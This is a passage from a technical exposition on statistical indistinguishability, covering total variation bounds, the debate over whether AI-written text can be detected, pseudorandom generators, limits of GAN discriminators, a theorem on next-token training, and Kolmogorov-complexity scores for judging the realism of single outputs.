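In the animal example, the best rule is to answer "real" if any picture shows a bird and "generated" otherwise. Any batch with a bird must be real, and any batch without one is at least as probable under Q as under P. The rule fails only when the batch is real but happens to contain no bird, which has probability $\tfrac12\times 0.75^n$. The TV between batches is therefore $1-0.75^n$:

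| Pictures seen | TV between batches | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 62.5% |
| 2 | 0.44 | 71.9% |
| 5 | 0.76 | 88.1% |
| 10 | 0.94 | 97.2% |
| 20 | 0.997 | 99.8% |

*Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) bounds this growth above and below for long texts that consist of independent pieces. The upper bound uses a coupling, a way of drawing a real and a generated item together so that they are identical with the highest possible probability, $1-\mathrm{TV}$. All $n$ pairs are then identical with probability $(1-\mathrm{TV})^n$, so the TV between batches is at most $1-(1-\mathrm{TV})^n$. The birdless model reaches this maximum.

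For the lower bound, the observer picks the event whose probabilities under P and Q differ most and counts how often it occurs in the batch of $n$ independent samples. The observer then guesses P or Q, depending on which has the expected count closer to the observed one. By a standard inequality for such counts, the probability of an error is at most $e^{-n\,\mathrm{TV}^2/2}$. If TV is above zero, this bound goes to zero as $n$ grows, so the observer can detect any fixed difference between P and Q, however small, with enough samples.

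The number of samples an observer needs depends on the kind of gap as well as its size. Suppose that half of the real pictures show cats and half show dogs. One model is perfect except that 1% of its pictures are smudges that never occur in reality. A second model's pictures are all perfect, but 51% of them show cats. Both models have a TV of 0.01, and with a single picture the best success rate is 50.5% for either. To reach 95%, an observer needs 230 pictures for the first model, because a single smudge proves that the pictures are generated, but about 27,000 for the second.

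### The dispute over detecting AI-written text

Much of the recent debate about this formula concerns AI-text detectors, which are distinguishers for text. A typical detector scores each text and flags it as AI-written if the score exceeds a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of AI texts it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human texts it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

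A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve, or AUROC, equals the probability that a random AI text scores higher than a random human text, with ties counting as half. A detector that does no better than chance has an AUROC of ½, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that for any detector

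$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le \tfrac12 + \mathrm{TV} - \tfrac12\mathrm{TV}^2,$$

where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of human and AI text. At any threshold, the flagged texts form an event, so the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV. It also can't exceed 1. The ROC curve therefore has to stay below a line that starts at height TV, rises at 45 degrees until it reaches 1 and is flat from there. In the unit square, the area above this line is a right triangle with two sides of length $1-\mathrm{TV}$. Subtracting its area, $\tfrac12(1-\mathrm{TV})^2$, from 1 gives the bound.

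At a TV of 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68. For a detector to catch 90% of AI texts while flagging only 1% of human ones, the TV must be at least 0.89. Detectors can't always reach the AUROC bound. In the animal example, the bound is 0.72, but the best possible scoring, which ranks dogs as most suspicious and birds as least, reaches 0.69. Sadasivan and colleagues construct cases in which a detector does reach the bound, so no tighter bound based on TV alone holds in general.

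The bound makes detection hard only if TV is small, and the evidence for that is weaker than the theorem. Sadasivan and colleagues trained small networks on artificial three-token texts, for which they could compute TV exactly, and found that it fell as the networks grew. For GPT-2, an early language model, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups. The estimated TV was again lower for larger versions. But sorting words into groups discards information, so the TV between the actual texts is at least as large as the TV between the sequences of groups, and may not follow the same trend. *Uncertainty in Authorship* calls detection a transient phenomenon because developers train language models to converge on human text. That describes the first phase of training more accurately than the later ones, in which developers deliberately move chatbots away from the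 distribution of human writing.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that an observer often has more than one text. To find out whether a bot runs a Twitter account, for instance, one can collect many of its posts. The AUROC bound then uses the TV between batches, which approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent posts grows. They conclude that detection is possible for any positive TV, and that the number of samples needed for an AUROC of $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to

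$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{TV}^2}\log\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

Under this formula, halving TV quadruples the number of samples needed. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) overstates this growth by calling it exponential. The formula is better read as giving a number of samples that is always enough, up to a constant factor, although Chakraborty and colleagues present it as a minimum. For the model with 1% smudges, the number of pictures needed grows only in proportion to 1/TV.

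In experiments on news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs, the AUROC of existing detectors rose from around 50% to 90% as the amount of text increased. Running the AI text through a paraphrasing program lowered one detector's performance by about 15%, but that detector still improved with more text.

Sadasivan and colleagues object that the reply assumes independent samples, whereas sentences in the same document are related, and a teacher can't ask a student for dozens of essays to check one. Chakraborty and colleagues, however, have a second theorem for dependent samples, in which the amount of text needed increases with the strength of the dependence. Schnell rightly sees no contradiction between the two sides, since one result limits what an observer can learn from a given amount of evidence and the other describes what happens as evidence accumulates. Schnell adds that a longer text can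 never make the best detector worse, but that without further assumptions the detector's error need not approach zero.

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly adds detail to these assumptions. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) studies detectors that average a score over all tokens. Because tokens depend on one another, $n$ of them carry only as much information as $\rho n$ independent ones, where $\rho$ is between 0 and 1. In one example with 200-token texts, a detector would need about 5.5 times as much text, or 1,100 tokens, to catch 80% of AI texts at a false positive rate of 5%. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) analyses Markov chains, sequences in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. It proves that, under certain conditions, the influence of the starting state fades exponentially. Distant parts of a long sequence are then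 almost independent, which is roughly the condition required for the argument from more text.

*Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) models Q as a mixture of many language models rather than a single one, and sets the threshold to keep the false positive rate at a chosen level. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) applies the AUROC bound and the reply about many samples to generated images.

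A low false positive rate doesn't make a flag reliable. Schnell gives the example of a detector that flags 95% of AI essays and 5% of human ones. If 1% of essays are AI-written, only about 16% of the flagged essays are AI-written.

### When the premises fail

Inferring indistinguishability from zero divergence depends on several premises, and each can fail in practice. One is that the divergence is strict. Theis refers only to "a divergence", and the claim is false under the looser definition. For example, the gap between the shares of cats is zero for the birdless model, but an observer can identify its pictures 62.5% of the time. Some common image scores can also be zero for unequal distributions.

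The true divergence also has to be zero, and an estimate of zero doesn't establish this. A hundred pictures from the model that draws 51% cats may happen to contain exactly as many cats as a hundred real ones. Training a classifier to tell the two sources apart has a similar limitation. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, notes that a classifier with accuracy $a$ on equal numbers of real and generated items shows that TV is at least $2a-1$. An accuracy of 80% thus implies a TV of at least 0.6, leaving aside sampling error. But an accuracy of 50% implies only that TV is at least zero, which is always true, so the sources may still differ and the classifier may just be poor at telling them apart.

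P must also be the distribution that the observer compares the text against. Garland points out that a university has no single distribution of human writing, because every student writes differently. If a model matches the pooled writing of all students exactly, a teacher who knows only the pool can't tell the model's essays from a random student's. But a teacher who has read a particular student's earlier work can compare the essay with a much narrower P, and may spot the difference at once. Garland therefore suggests that universities build writing profiles from several submissions.

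The same variety causes false accusations. If a detector catches 80% of AI essays and a student's writing has a TV of 0.05 from AI text, the detector must flag at least 75% of that student's honest essays. If a tenth of students write this way, the average false positive rate is at least 7.5%. Garland stresses that these figures are hypothetical. Schnell cites a 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers. This doesn't show that the essays were close to AI text in TV, because the detectors may have been far from optimal. Schnell also cites Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors for one exam and reported near-perfect separation with no disadvantage for non-native speakers.

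Another premise is that the observer sees only the item. If a generated photograph's file lacks the camera data that real files contain, anyone who opens the file can identify it, however perfect the picture. TV may then be 1 when measured on the picture and its data together, even though the distributions of the pictures alone match exactly. Sadasivan and colleagues describe a detector that stores a language model's past outputs in a database and searches it for similar passages. It could catch even a model with Q equal to P, because it relies on a record of what the model wrote, not on flaws in the writing. Signed records of how a text was produced have a similar effect. A watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern in the output, can work differently because, as Schnell describes it, adding one changes Q itself.

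Context can also give an observer extra information. Hamdi, Wagner and Gündüz (2025), in *Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-off with Strong Realism Constraints*, distinguish between matching the distribution of the output alone and matching the joint distribution of the output and some side information, such as the previous frame of a video. A generated frame may be a flawless picture by itself but fail to follow from the frame before it. Schnell shows that when the observer can ask questions, the best success rate depends on the largest TV that any line of questioning can produce, so a match on one prompt does not prevent detection if the observer can choose another.

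Finally, an observer who sees several outputs can use any dependence between them. For example, a generator might draw one picture from P when it starts and then repeat that picture forever. Across many separate runs, its first output and its hundredth both have distribution P. The divergence for a single picture is therefore zero, and an observer who sees one picture from one run can't do better than chance at telling whether it is real or generated.

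Two pictures are enough to detect the generator. If P covers a million equally likely pictures, two independent real pictures match with a probability of only one in a million, while two from the generator always match. An observer who answers "generated" whenever the pictures match is wrong with a probability of one in two million. The repetition itself is the evidence, so a longer sequence doesn't contain more varied evidence, as the text-detection argument assumes it does.

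To rule out such cases, Hamdi and colleagues require the joint distribution of the whole output sequence to match that of the real data. An observer's best success rate is then ½ plus half the TV between the distributions of whole sequences. They also consider a slightly weaker requirement, that this TV approach zero as the sequence grows, and prove that exact matching is often no harder to achieve in their compression problem.

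Their real data are independent draws, but the same principle applies when real items depend on one another. An observer could easily tell forty independently generated photographs from a holiday album with forty shots of the same beach, even if each generated photograph were a perfect draw from P, because the generated photographs would have too little in common.

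## Observers with limited computing power

Zero divergence makes P and Q indistinguishable even to an observer who can apply any rule, however long it takes to compute. Real observers (people, programs and neural networks) can each apply only some rules, so they may be unable to distinguish P from Q even when the divergence isn't zero. P and Q can be about as far apart as two distributions can get while every feasible test still does no better than chance.

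### Advantage against a class of tests

A test is a function $g$ that returns 1 or 0 for each item. Its advantage is the difference between how often it returns 1 on real items and on generated ones. P and Q are indistinguishable up to $\varepsilon$ for a class $\mathcal{G}$ of tests if no test in the class has an advantage above $\varepsilon$. The success rate depends on the advantage in the same way as it does on TV, so an advantage of 0.02 means a success rate of 51%.

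The largest advantage in the class is a measure of distance. Like TV, the Wasserstein distance and MMD, it is an integral probability metric, which is the largest gap that any permitted test shows between its averages on real and generated items. In *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026) call this distance the "fooling distance" when the tests return only 0 or 1 and the class is limited. If the class contains every such test, the fooling distance is TV, and removing tests can only lower it.

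Bun and colleagues give the example of medical records from patients with a certain disease, each a list of yes-or-no features. The total variation (TV) distance between the records and the uniform distribution would be nonzero for any difference between them. Bun and colleagues instead ask whether a small decision tree, a short series of questions about the features, can pick out a group that is overrepresented among the patients. Using only a limited class of tests, such as small decision trees, also makes the distance much easier to estimate from samples.

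Limiting the observer may mean that the distance is no longer strict, so it can be zero even when the two distributions differ. For instance, an observer who can recognise only cats won't notice that birds are missing from the generated data. That observer lacks knowledge, but even one who knows exactly how both distributions work can fail to tell them apart with too little computing time.

### A short seed and a long string

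A pseudorandom generator is a program that uses a fixed calculation to turn a short string of random bits, the seed, into a longer string. Suppose it stretches $n$ bits to $2n$. Let P be the uniform distribution over all strings of $2n$ bits, and let Q be the distribution of the program's output when the seed is random.

There are $2^{2n}$ strings but only $2^n$ seeds, so the program can produce at most one string in every $2^n$. Let $A$ be the set of strings that it can produce. Then $Q(A) = 1$ and $P(A) \le 2^{-n}$, which gives

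$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \ge 1 - 2^{-n}.$$

With $n = 128$, TV is within $3\times10^{-39}$ of its maximum. KL(P‖Q) is infinite, and KL(Q‖P) is at least 128 bits.

An observer with unlimited computing power would run the generator on every seed and answer "generated" if any output matched the string. For $n = 128$, a computer that tried a trillion seeds a second would need about $10^{19}$ years to try them all. A generator is secure if every efficient test, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some power of $n$, has at most a negligible advantage over guessing. An advantage is negligible if, for every positive $k$, it falls below $1/n^k$ once $n$ is large enough. When a generator is secure, cryptographers call P and Q computationally indistinguishable.

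Nobody has proved that secure generators exist. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) explains that they exist if and only if one-way functions do. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse on a typical output, and multiplying two large primes is a well-known candidate. A proof that such functions exist would also settle P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Much of modern cryptography depends on the assumption that one-way functions exist, which Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) also make in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*.

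An unlimited observer can detect any fixed difference between P and Q by looking at enough items, but extra items do little to help an efficient observer tell pseudorandom strings from random ones. Suppose a test could tell a batch of $m$ random strings from a batch of $m$ pseudorandom ones with advantage $\delta$. If the random strings are replaced with pseudorandom ones one at a time, the $m$ replacements together shift the test's average output by $\delta$, so at least one of them shifts it by $\delta/m$ or more. An observer could test a single string with an advantage of at least $\delta/m$ by putting it in that position and filling the rest of the batch, which takes only random bits and the program that generates the pseudorandom strings. If every efficient observer's advantage on a single string is negligible, $\delta$ is negligible too, for any $m$ that grows no faster than a power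 of $n$.

Generative models are similar, because their "random" numbers usually come from a seed. An image generator that takes all its noise from a 64-bit seed can produce at most $2^{64}$ (about $1.8\times10^{19}$) pictures for a given prompt. If P spreads its probability evenly over vastly more pictures than that, TV is practically 1, but nobody could find this particular defect by looking at the pictures.

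### Discriminators with a limited number of parameters

*Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) proved a related result without a cryptographic assumption. It defines the neural net distance as the integral probability metric whose tests are neural networks with at most $p$ parameters and outputs between 0 and 1. GAN training uses a distance of this kind rather than JS or Wasserstein, because the discriminator is always a network of some fixed size.

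Arora and colleagues consider a Q that produces only $m$ items, drawn at random from P, each equally often. They show that if $m$ is at least $p/\varepsilon^2$, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, then with very high probability no discriminator with $p$ parameters has an advantage above $\varepsilon$. For any one discriminator, the average output over the $m$ items is probably close to its average over P, and the chance of an error above $\varepsilon$ shrinks exponentially with $m\varepsilon^2$. The number of meaningfully different discriminators grows roughly exponentially with $p$, so once $m\varepsilon^2$ is well above $p$, the averages are accurate for all of them at once.

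For a discriminator with a million parameters and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $p/\varepsilon^2$ is 100 million. A model that can produce only 100 million pictures omits nearly every possible photograph, and if P is continuous, TV and JS are at their maximum however large $m$ is. Training the discriminator on more real examples doesn't help, because its size limits it. A network big enough to store all the generated pictures could recognise every one of them.

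Arora and colleagues suggest that if human vision also works like a network of moderate size, pictures could look realistic to people even though the model has not learned the real distribution. But their theorem covers only tests of one picture at a time. An observer who could compare about 12,000 draws from 100 million pictures would have an even chance of finding an exact repeat.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017) show in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs* that a neural net distance of zero implies that P equals Q if weighted sums of the tests, plus constants, can approximate every bounded continuous function as closely as one likes. If P and Q give the same average for every test, they also give the same average for any weighted sum of the tests, and so for any function that such sums approximate. The averages of all bounded continuous functions determine a distribution,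 so P and Q must be equal. If the space of items is compact, the condition is also necessary.

Even networks with a single neuron meet this condition on a compact space if the neuron computes $\max(0, w\cdot x+b)$, the widely used rectified linear unit (ReLU). In one dimension, this is because the average of $\max(0, x-t)$ falls as the threshold $t$ rises, at a rate equal to the probability that $x$ exceeds $t$. The averages for all $t$ therefore determine the probability of every interval.

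This doesn't contradict Arora and colleagues, whose discriminators have a small advantage rather than none. Suppose that P is uniform between 0 and 1, and that Q produces only the ten numbers 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, equally often. TV is 1, but for tests of the form $\max(0, x-t)$, the two averages never differ by more than 1/800. If Q uses a hundred evenly spaced numbers instead, the largest difference is 1/80,000, and TV is still 1. Zhang and colleagues warn that a neural net distance can be small for very different distributions, and give this as a reason to use larger discriminators than the condition requires.

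### Small generators and large discriminators

In Arora and colleagues' example, the model must store more items than the discriminator has parameters. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows that, under a cryptographic assumption, even a discriminator much larger than the generator can fail to detect that the generated data differ from the real data.

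If local pseudorandom generators exist, in which each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits, then it is possible to construct ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers that turn Gaussian noise into samples that are hard to tell from the target distribution. Every ReLU discriminator of polynomial size whose output doesn't change too steeply with its input has a negligible advantage against these samples, but their Wasserstein distance from the target distribution stays above a fixed constant. The generated items are thus wrong by a substantial distance, whereas in the example with evenly spaced numbers every generated item lies close to real ones.

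The result holds for a broad family of targets, including the outputs of certain random neural networks. Another network of moderate size could reproduce each of these targets perfectly, so the failure isn't due to the target being too complicated to generate. It isn't due to a shortage of data either, because the advantage is defined by the true averages over P and Q. However, the result only shows that such a generator exists, and gives no reason to think that ordinary GAN training would produce one.

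Chen and colleagues also built an example from a candidate generator proposed by Oded Goldreich. A discriminator they trained by standard methods could not distinguish its output from uniform random bits. One failed training run is weak evidence of security, but researchers have proved that several broad families of algorithms cannot break this candidate. A proof that covers all efficient discriminators is probably a long way off. Chen and colleagues show that an unconditional proof for an explicit generator with modest stretch would resolve long-standing problems about the power of circuits, even if it covered only discriminators with a fixed number of layers and slightly more nodes than the output has coordinates.

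Some efficient networks can easily tell real images from the output of the image generators that researchers have tested. In *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images*, Rafi, Rosa and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to separate real images from the output of several GANs, diffusion models and other generators. People increasingly struggle with this task, but the classifiers did well even after the researchers removed much of the detail from both sets of images and trained new classifiers on the simplified images. With handwritten digits from an older GAN, one classifier was still right 80% of the time after heavy blurring. For faces of 256 by 256 pixels, accuracy came close to 50% only once the researchers had shrunk the pictures to about 4 by 4 pixels.

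### How next-token training defeats bounded distinguishers

*Defensive Generation* (2026) describes an efficient procedure for building models that no test in a pre-specified class can falsify from the observed data. In basic training, developers of language models specify no tests and only minimise the error in predicting the next token. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove that this objective can nevertheless yield a model that passes every test up to a chosen size.

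Their observer is a next-$k$-token distinguisher. It receives the beginning of a document and the next $k$ tokens, and returns 0 or 1. For example, it might return 1 if a line of arithmetic contains a mistake. To measure its advantage, take a real document, cut it at some position, and let the model continue from there. Writing $s_i$ for the real text before position $i$ and $w$ for the next $k$ tokens, the advantage over documents of $n$ tokens is

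$$a(d) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{s_i}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q(\cdot\mid s_i)}\,d(s_i,w) - \mathbb{E}_{w\sim P(\cdot\mid s_i)}\,d(s_i,w)\Big].$$

This is the rate at which the distinguisher flags the model's continuations, minus the rate at which it flags the real ones. If the difference is negative, swapping the distinguisher's 0s and 1s makes it positive.

A successful distinguisher can be turned into an improvement of the model. If its advantage is $\alpha$, multiply the probability of every continuation it flags by $e^{-\alpha}$, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1:

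$$Q'(w\mid s) = \frac{Q(w\mid s)\,e^{-\alpha\, d(s,w)}}{Z(s)}.$$

Suppose a distinguisher flags 30% of the model's continuations and 20% of the real ones, so its advantage $\alpha$ is 0.1. Then $Z = 0.7 + 0.3e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.971, and the flagged share of the model's output falls from 30% to 27.9%. KL(P‖Q) for this block of text changes by $0.1\times0.2 + \ln Z$, or about −0.009 nats. In general, it falls by at least $\alpha^2/2$ for a block on which the advantage is $\alpha$.

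Blocks that overlap can't all be adjusted together, but a document contains about $n/k$ blocks that don't overlap. There are $k$ possible starting points for the first block, and at least one of them gives blocks whose average advantage is no lower than the overall average. By adjusting those blocks, Cao and Vempala obtain

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q') \le \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) - \frac{\alpha^2 n}{4k}.$$

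The next-token loss is the average of $-\log Q$ per token on real text. Minimising it is a form of maximum likelihood training, so this fall in KL lowers the loss by at least $\alpha^2/4k$ per token.

The improved model must also be a network of reasonable size. Cao and Vempala work with recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read a text one token at a time and keep a running memory of it. Each improvement adds the distinguisher, some nodes for bookkeeping and a second copy of the memory. A simple construction would use two copies of the whole network, roughly doubling its size each time.

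Suppose that developers find the RNN with the lowest loss at a given size, and that the next size up lowers the loss by less than $\varepsilon^2/4k$. Then no distinguisher within the size limit can have an advantage above $\varepsilon$, and developers can conclude this without searching for distinguishers or knowing what they test. If a distinguisher did have a larger advantage, building it into the model would produce an RNN that fits within the next size and lowers the loss by more than $\varepsilon^2/4k$, contradicting the assumption.

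Most sizes meet this requirement, because the loss can fall by only a limited amount. A model that picks every token uniformly from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens has a loss of $\log V$, and the loss is never negative, so at most $4k\log V/\varepsilon^2$ steps up in size can lower it by $\varepsilon^2/4k$ or more. Cao and Vempala choose the starting size at random from a range ten times as long, so training two models is enough with a probability of at least 0.9.

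For distinguishers with up to $\ell$ nodes and a fixed vocabulary, the model needs at most on the order of

$$\frac{k^2(\ell + k)}{\varepsilon^4}$$

nodes. The length of the document doesn't appear in this bound. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the bound by 16. The constants are large, too: for $k = 10$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\ell = 1{,}000$ and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the explicit bound in the proof comes to about $4.6\times10^{15}$ nodes. That many nodes are sufficient, but far fewer may do.

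Pinsker's inequality gives a more direct guarantee, but only when the KL divergence is small. Cao and Vempala use it to show that the advantage is at most $\sqrt{k\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)/2n}$. With $k = 10$ and a KL divergence of 0.3 nats per token, this bound is above 1, so it doesn't limit the advantage. Their main theorem can still apply at this divergence, because it requires only that a slightly larger network could not reduce the divergence much further.

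### What the theorem does not cover

The bound on size does not include a practical bound on running time. To adjust the probabilities, the improved model goes through every possible continuation of $k$ tokens. With $k = 10$ and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $10^{47}$ continuations, and each further improvement multiplies the running time again. The guaranteed model may therefore need exponentially more time than the distinguishers it defeats.

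Cao and Vempala think this is unavoidable for some kinds of text. One example is documents that state a large number and then its prime factors. A small program can check the factors by multiplying them, but a model that has just read the number has to find them. If factoring is hard, every efficient token-by-token model has a TV of at least 0.99 from the distribution of these documents once the numbers are long enough. A program that can write the document in any order can avoid factoring by picking the primes first and multiplying them.

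Arnon and colleagues show that better training can't remove this kind of obstacle. A program that chooses each token from the visible text alone can't efficiently reproduce the distribution of a secure pseudorandom generator's output, even if the program's designer knows the generator. A program with $b$ bits of private memory could store a $b$-bit seed, but simulating that program without the memory multiplies its size by roughly $2^b$. Failing to reproduce the generator's distribution matters less to a limited observer than getting prime factors wrong, because an efficient check exposes wrong factors, while no efficient test can distinguish the generator's output from plain random bits, which any such program can produce.

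The theorem also assumes that developers reach the lowest possible loss for each model size, while training only approaches it. With $k = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the critical difference in loss is 0.00025 nats per token. If a model's loss is that far above the minimum, the same argument guarantees only that the advantage is below about 0.14, instead of 0.1. The theorem averages loss over the true distribution rather than a training set, and Cao and Vempala do not establish how much text developers would need. Their proof covers RNNs, not the transformers behind most current language models.

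Cao and Vempala's definition of advantage also limits the result. It averages over positions, so a distinguisher that is always right at 1% of positions and no better than chance elsewhere has an advantage of only 0.01. They present the result as an answer to the worry that small errors accumulate as a model writes, but every continuation starts from real text, so the result only covers errors that build up within $k$ tokens. After that, the model is continuing its own text, and the theorem gives no direct guarantee about what it writes next.

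## Judging the realism of a single output

A divergence compares whole distributions, but someone judging a restored photograph or a generated portrait often has only one item. Theis looks for a function $U(x)$ that is low when an item $x$ is a plausible draw from P and high when it is not. A program that fills a hole in a photograph could then search for the filling with the lowest score. This is a harder use for $U$ than detection, because a detector only has to recognise the faults that actually occur, while a search will tend towards any fault that the score misses.

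### Why high probability is not enough

The probability $P(x)$ is not a reliable measure of the realism of an item $x$, even though an item with a low probability seems unlikely to have come from $P$. Theis's counterexample is a slightly biased coin. Suppose a program simulates 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most probable sequence is 1,000 heads in a row. It is about 300 million times as probable as any particular sequence with the expected 510 heads, but anyone who saw it would suspect a bug in the program.

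Counting the heads would expose this bug, but not a program that strictly alternates heads and tails. One could add a test for that exact sequence, because its probability under P is only about $2^{-1000}$. But every sequence has a tiny probability, so adding such a test for each one would reject every output.

A ranking of continuous outputs by probability density depends on how the data are recorded. If $x$ follows an exponential distribution with rate 1, its density is highest at zero, so values near zero rank as the most realistic. Recording $y = e^{-x}$ instead makes the distribution uniform, so all values rank as equally realistic.

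Image models show the same problem. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) trained the image model PixelCNN++ on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs. They measured $-\log_2 P(x)$, using the model's probabilities as P. The average was 2.21 bits per colour value for CIFAR10 photographs the model had not trained on, 1.19 for photographs of house numbers and 0.25 for images of a single colour. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the model gives a single-colour image roughly $2^{6000}$ times the probability of a typical CIFAR10 photograph.

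### Why typicality is not enough

In a long sequence of independent draws, $-\log P(x)$ divided by the length is almost certain to be close to the entropy of a single draw. A realistic sequence should therefore have about the usual probability, not the highest. This suggests the score $|-\log P(x) - H|$, where $H$ is the entropy of P. Theorists call sequences with a low score typical. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, built a test on this idea and detected foreign images in several cases where probability had failed.

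Serrà and colleagues tried a simple version on a model trained on CIFAR10. Its AUROC was 0.83 for telling house numbers from CIFAR10 images, but 0.41 for celebrity faces, which is worse than chance.

A typical item need not be realistic. Every sequence of 1,000 fair coin tosses has a probability of exactly $2^{-1000}$, so every sequence is perfectly typical, including 1,000 heads. If P is Gaussian noise, typicality constrains little more than the overall size of the pixel values. A program that adjusted a photograph until it was typical of this noise would change the contrast and leave the picture recognisable.

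A stricter version, strong typicality, compares how often each symbol occurs in a sequence with the symbol's probability. This works for long sequences, but if a whole picture $x$ counts as one symbol, the score is $2 - 2P(x)$, which again depends only on the picture's probability. Treating the picture as a sequence of patches would ignore how the patches fit together and wrongly assume that every realistic picture contains the same mix of patches as the whole collection.

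Theis argues that probability and typicality are the wrong measures because they only describe how usual $x$ would be if it came from P. The aim is to find out whether $x$ did come from P, which depends on what else could have produced it. For example, a run of 1,000 heads is suspicious because a program that always prints heads would explain it far better than a fair coin.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the universal critic

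The Kolmogorov complexity of an item, $K(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$ and stops. Theis's proposed score, the universal critic, is

$$U(x) = -\log_2 P(x) - K(x).$$

An efficient code for P uses $-\log_2 P(x)$ bits to encode $x$, so $U$ is that length minus the length of the shortest description of $x$. A large $U$ means that $x$ has a regularity that P does not account for. In algorithmic information theory, this quantity is called randomness deficiency.

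For 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the scores are roughly as follows:

| Sequence | $-\log_2 P(x)$ | $K(x)$ | $U(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 1,000 | 10 plus a constant | 990 less a constant |
| Heads and tails in turn | 1,000 | 10 plus a larger constant | 990 less a larger constant |
| No pattern | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The program for all heads consists of the number 1,000, which takes about 10 bits, and an instruction to print heads that many times. The constant here includes the few extra bits that tell the computer where the number ends. For a sequence with no pattern, the shortest program has to contain the whole sequence. Nearly all sequences are like this, because there are far fewer short programs than sequences. Fewer than $2^{990}$ programs are shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one sequence in 1,024 can have such a program.

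The universal critic also handles the plain images. PixelCNN++ assigns them about 770 bits on average, but a program needs 24 bits to specify the colour, plus a constant number for the instruction to fill the picture. The score is therefore about 740 minus a constant.

Real items rarely score high, whatever P is. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* derives this from a property of programs. If no program is the beginning of another, the sum of $2^{-K(x)}$ over all items is at most 1. Therefore

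$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[2^{U(x)}\big] = \sum_x P(x)\,\frac{2^{-K(x)}}{P(x)} \le 1,$$

and by Markov's inequality, a real item scores $m$ bits or more with a probability of at most $2^{-m}$. For a score of 20 bits, that is less than one in a million.

### How the average score relates to the KL divergence

Up to a constant, $K(x)$ equals $-\log_2 S(x)$, where

$$S(x) = \sum_n \pi_n Q_n(x)$$

is a mixture of all the distributions that a program can compute. The weights $\pi_n$ are positive and can favour distributions with short descriptions. If $S$ defines $K$ in this way, the universal critic is $\log_2\big(S(x)/P(x)\big)$. It compares the hypothesis that P produced $x$ with the hypothesis that some other computable process did.

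This form makes it possible to bound the average score of a model's outputs. Let $L(Q) = \log_2(1/\pi_Q)$ be the description length of Q, where $\pi_Q$ is its weight in the mixture. For the upper bound,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) - \mathbb{E}_Q[U(x)] = \mathbb{E}_Q\left[\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{S(x)}\right] \ge 0,$$

for the same reason that a KL divergence is never negative. For the lower bound, $S(x)$ includes the term $\pi_Q Q(x)$ and no other term is negative, so $\log_2 S(x) \ge \log_2 Q(x) - L(Q)$. Subtracting $\log_2 P(x)$ and averaging over Q gives

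$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) - L(Q) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_Q[U(x)] \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P).$$

If a model is far from P and has a short description, its outputs must therefore score high on average. A program that always prints 1,000 heads has a KL divergence of 1,000 bits from a fair coin and a description of about 10 bits plus a constant. A white noise generator also has a short description, even though its outputs vary, so they score high when P is a distribution over photographs.

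The model that never draws a bird has a KL(Q‖P) of 0.5 bits. Describing the model takes more bits than that, so the lower bound is negative and guarantees nothing about a single picture. This is the right result, because each of the model's pictures could have been a real one.

### Scoring a batch

With a batch of $B$ independent items, the missing birds become visible. The batched critic compares the probability of the whole batch under the mixture with its probability under P:

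$$U^B(x_1,\dots,x_B) = \log_2 \sum_n \pi_n \prod_{b=1}^{B} Q_n(x_b) \;-\; \log_2 \prod_{b=1}^{B} P(x_b).$$

The KL divergence between batches is $B$ times the divergence for one item, but the model needs describing only once. Dividing by $B$ gives

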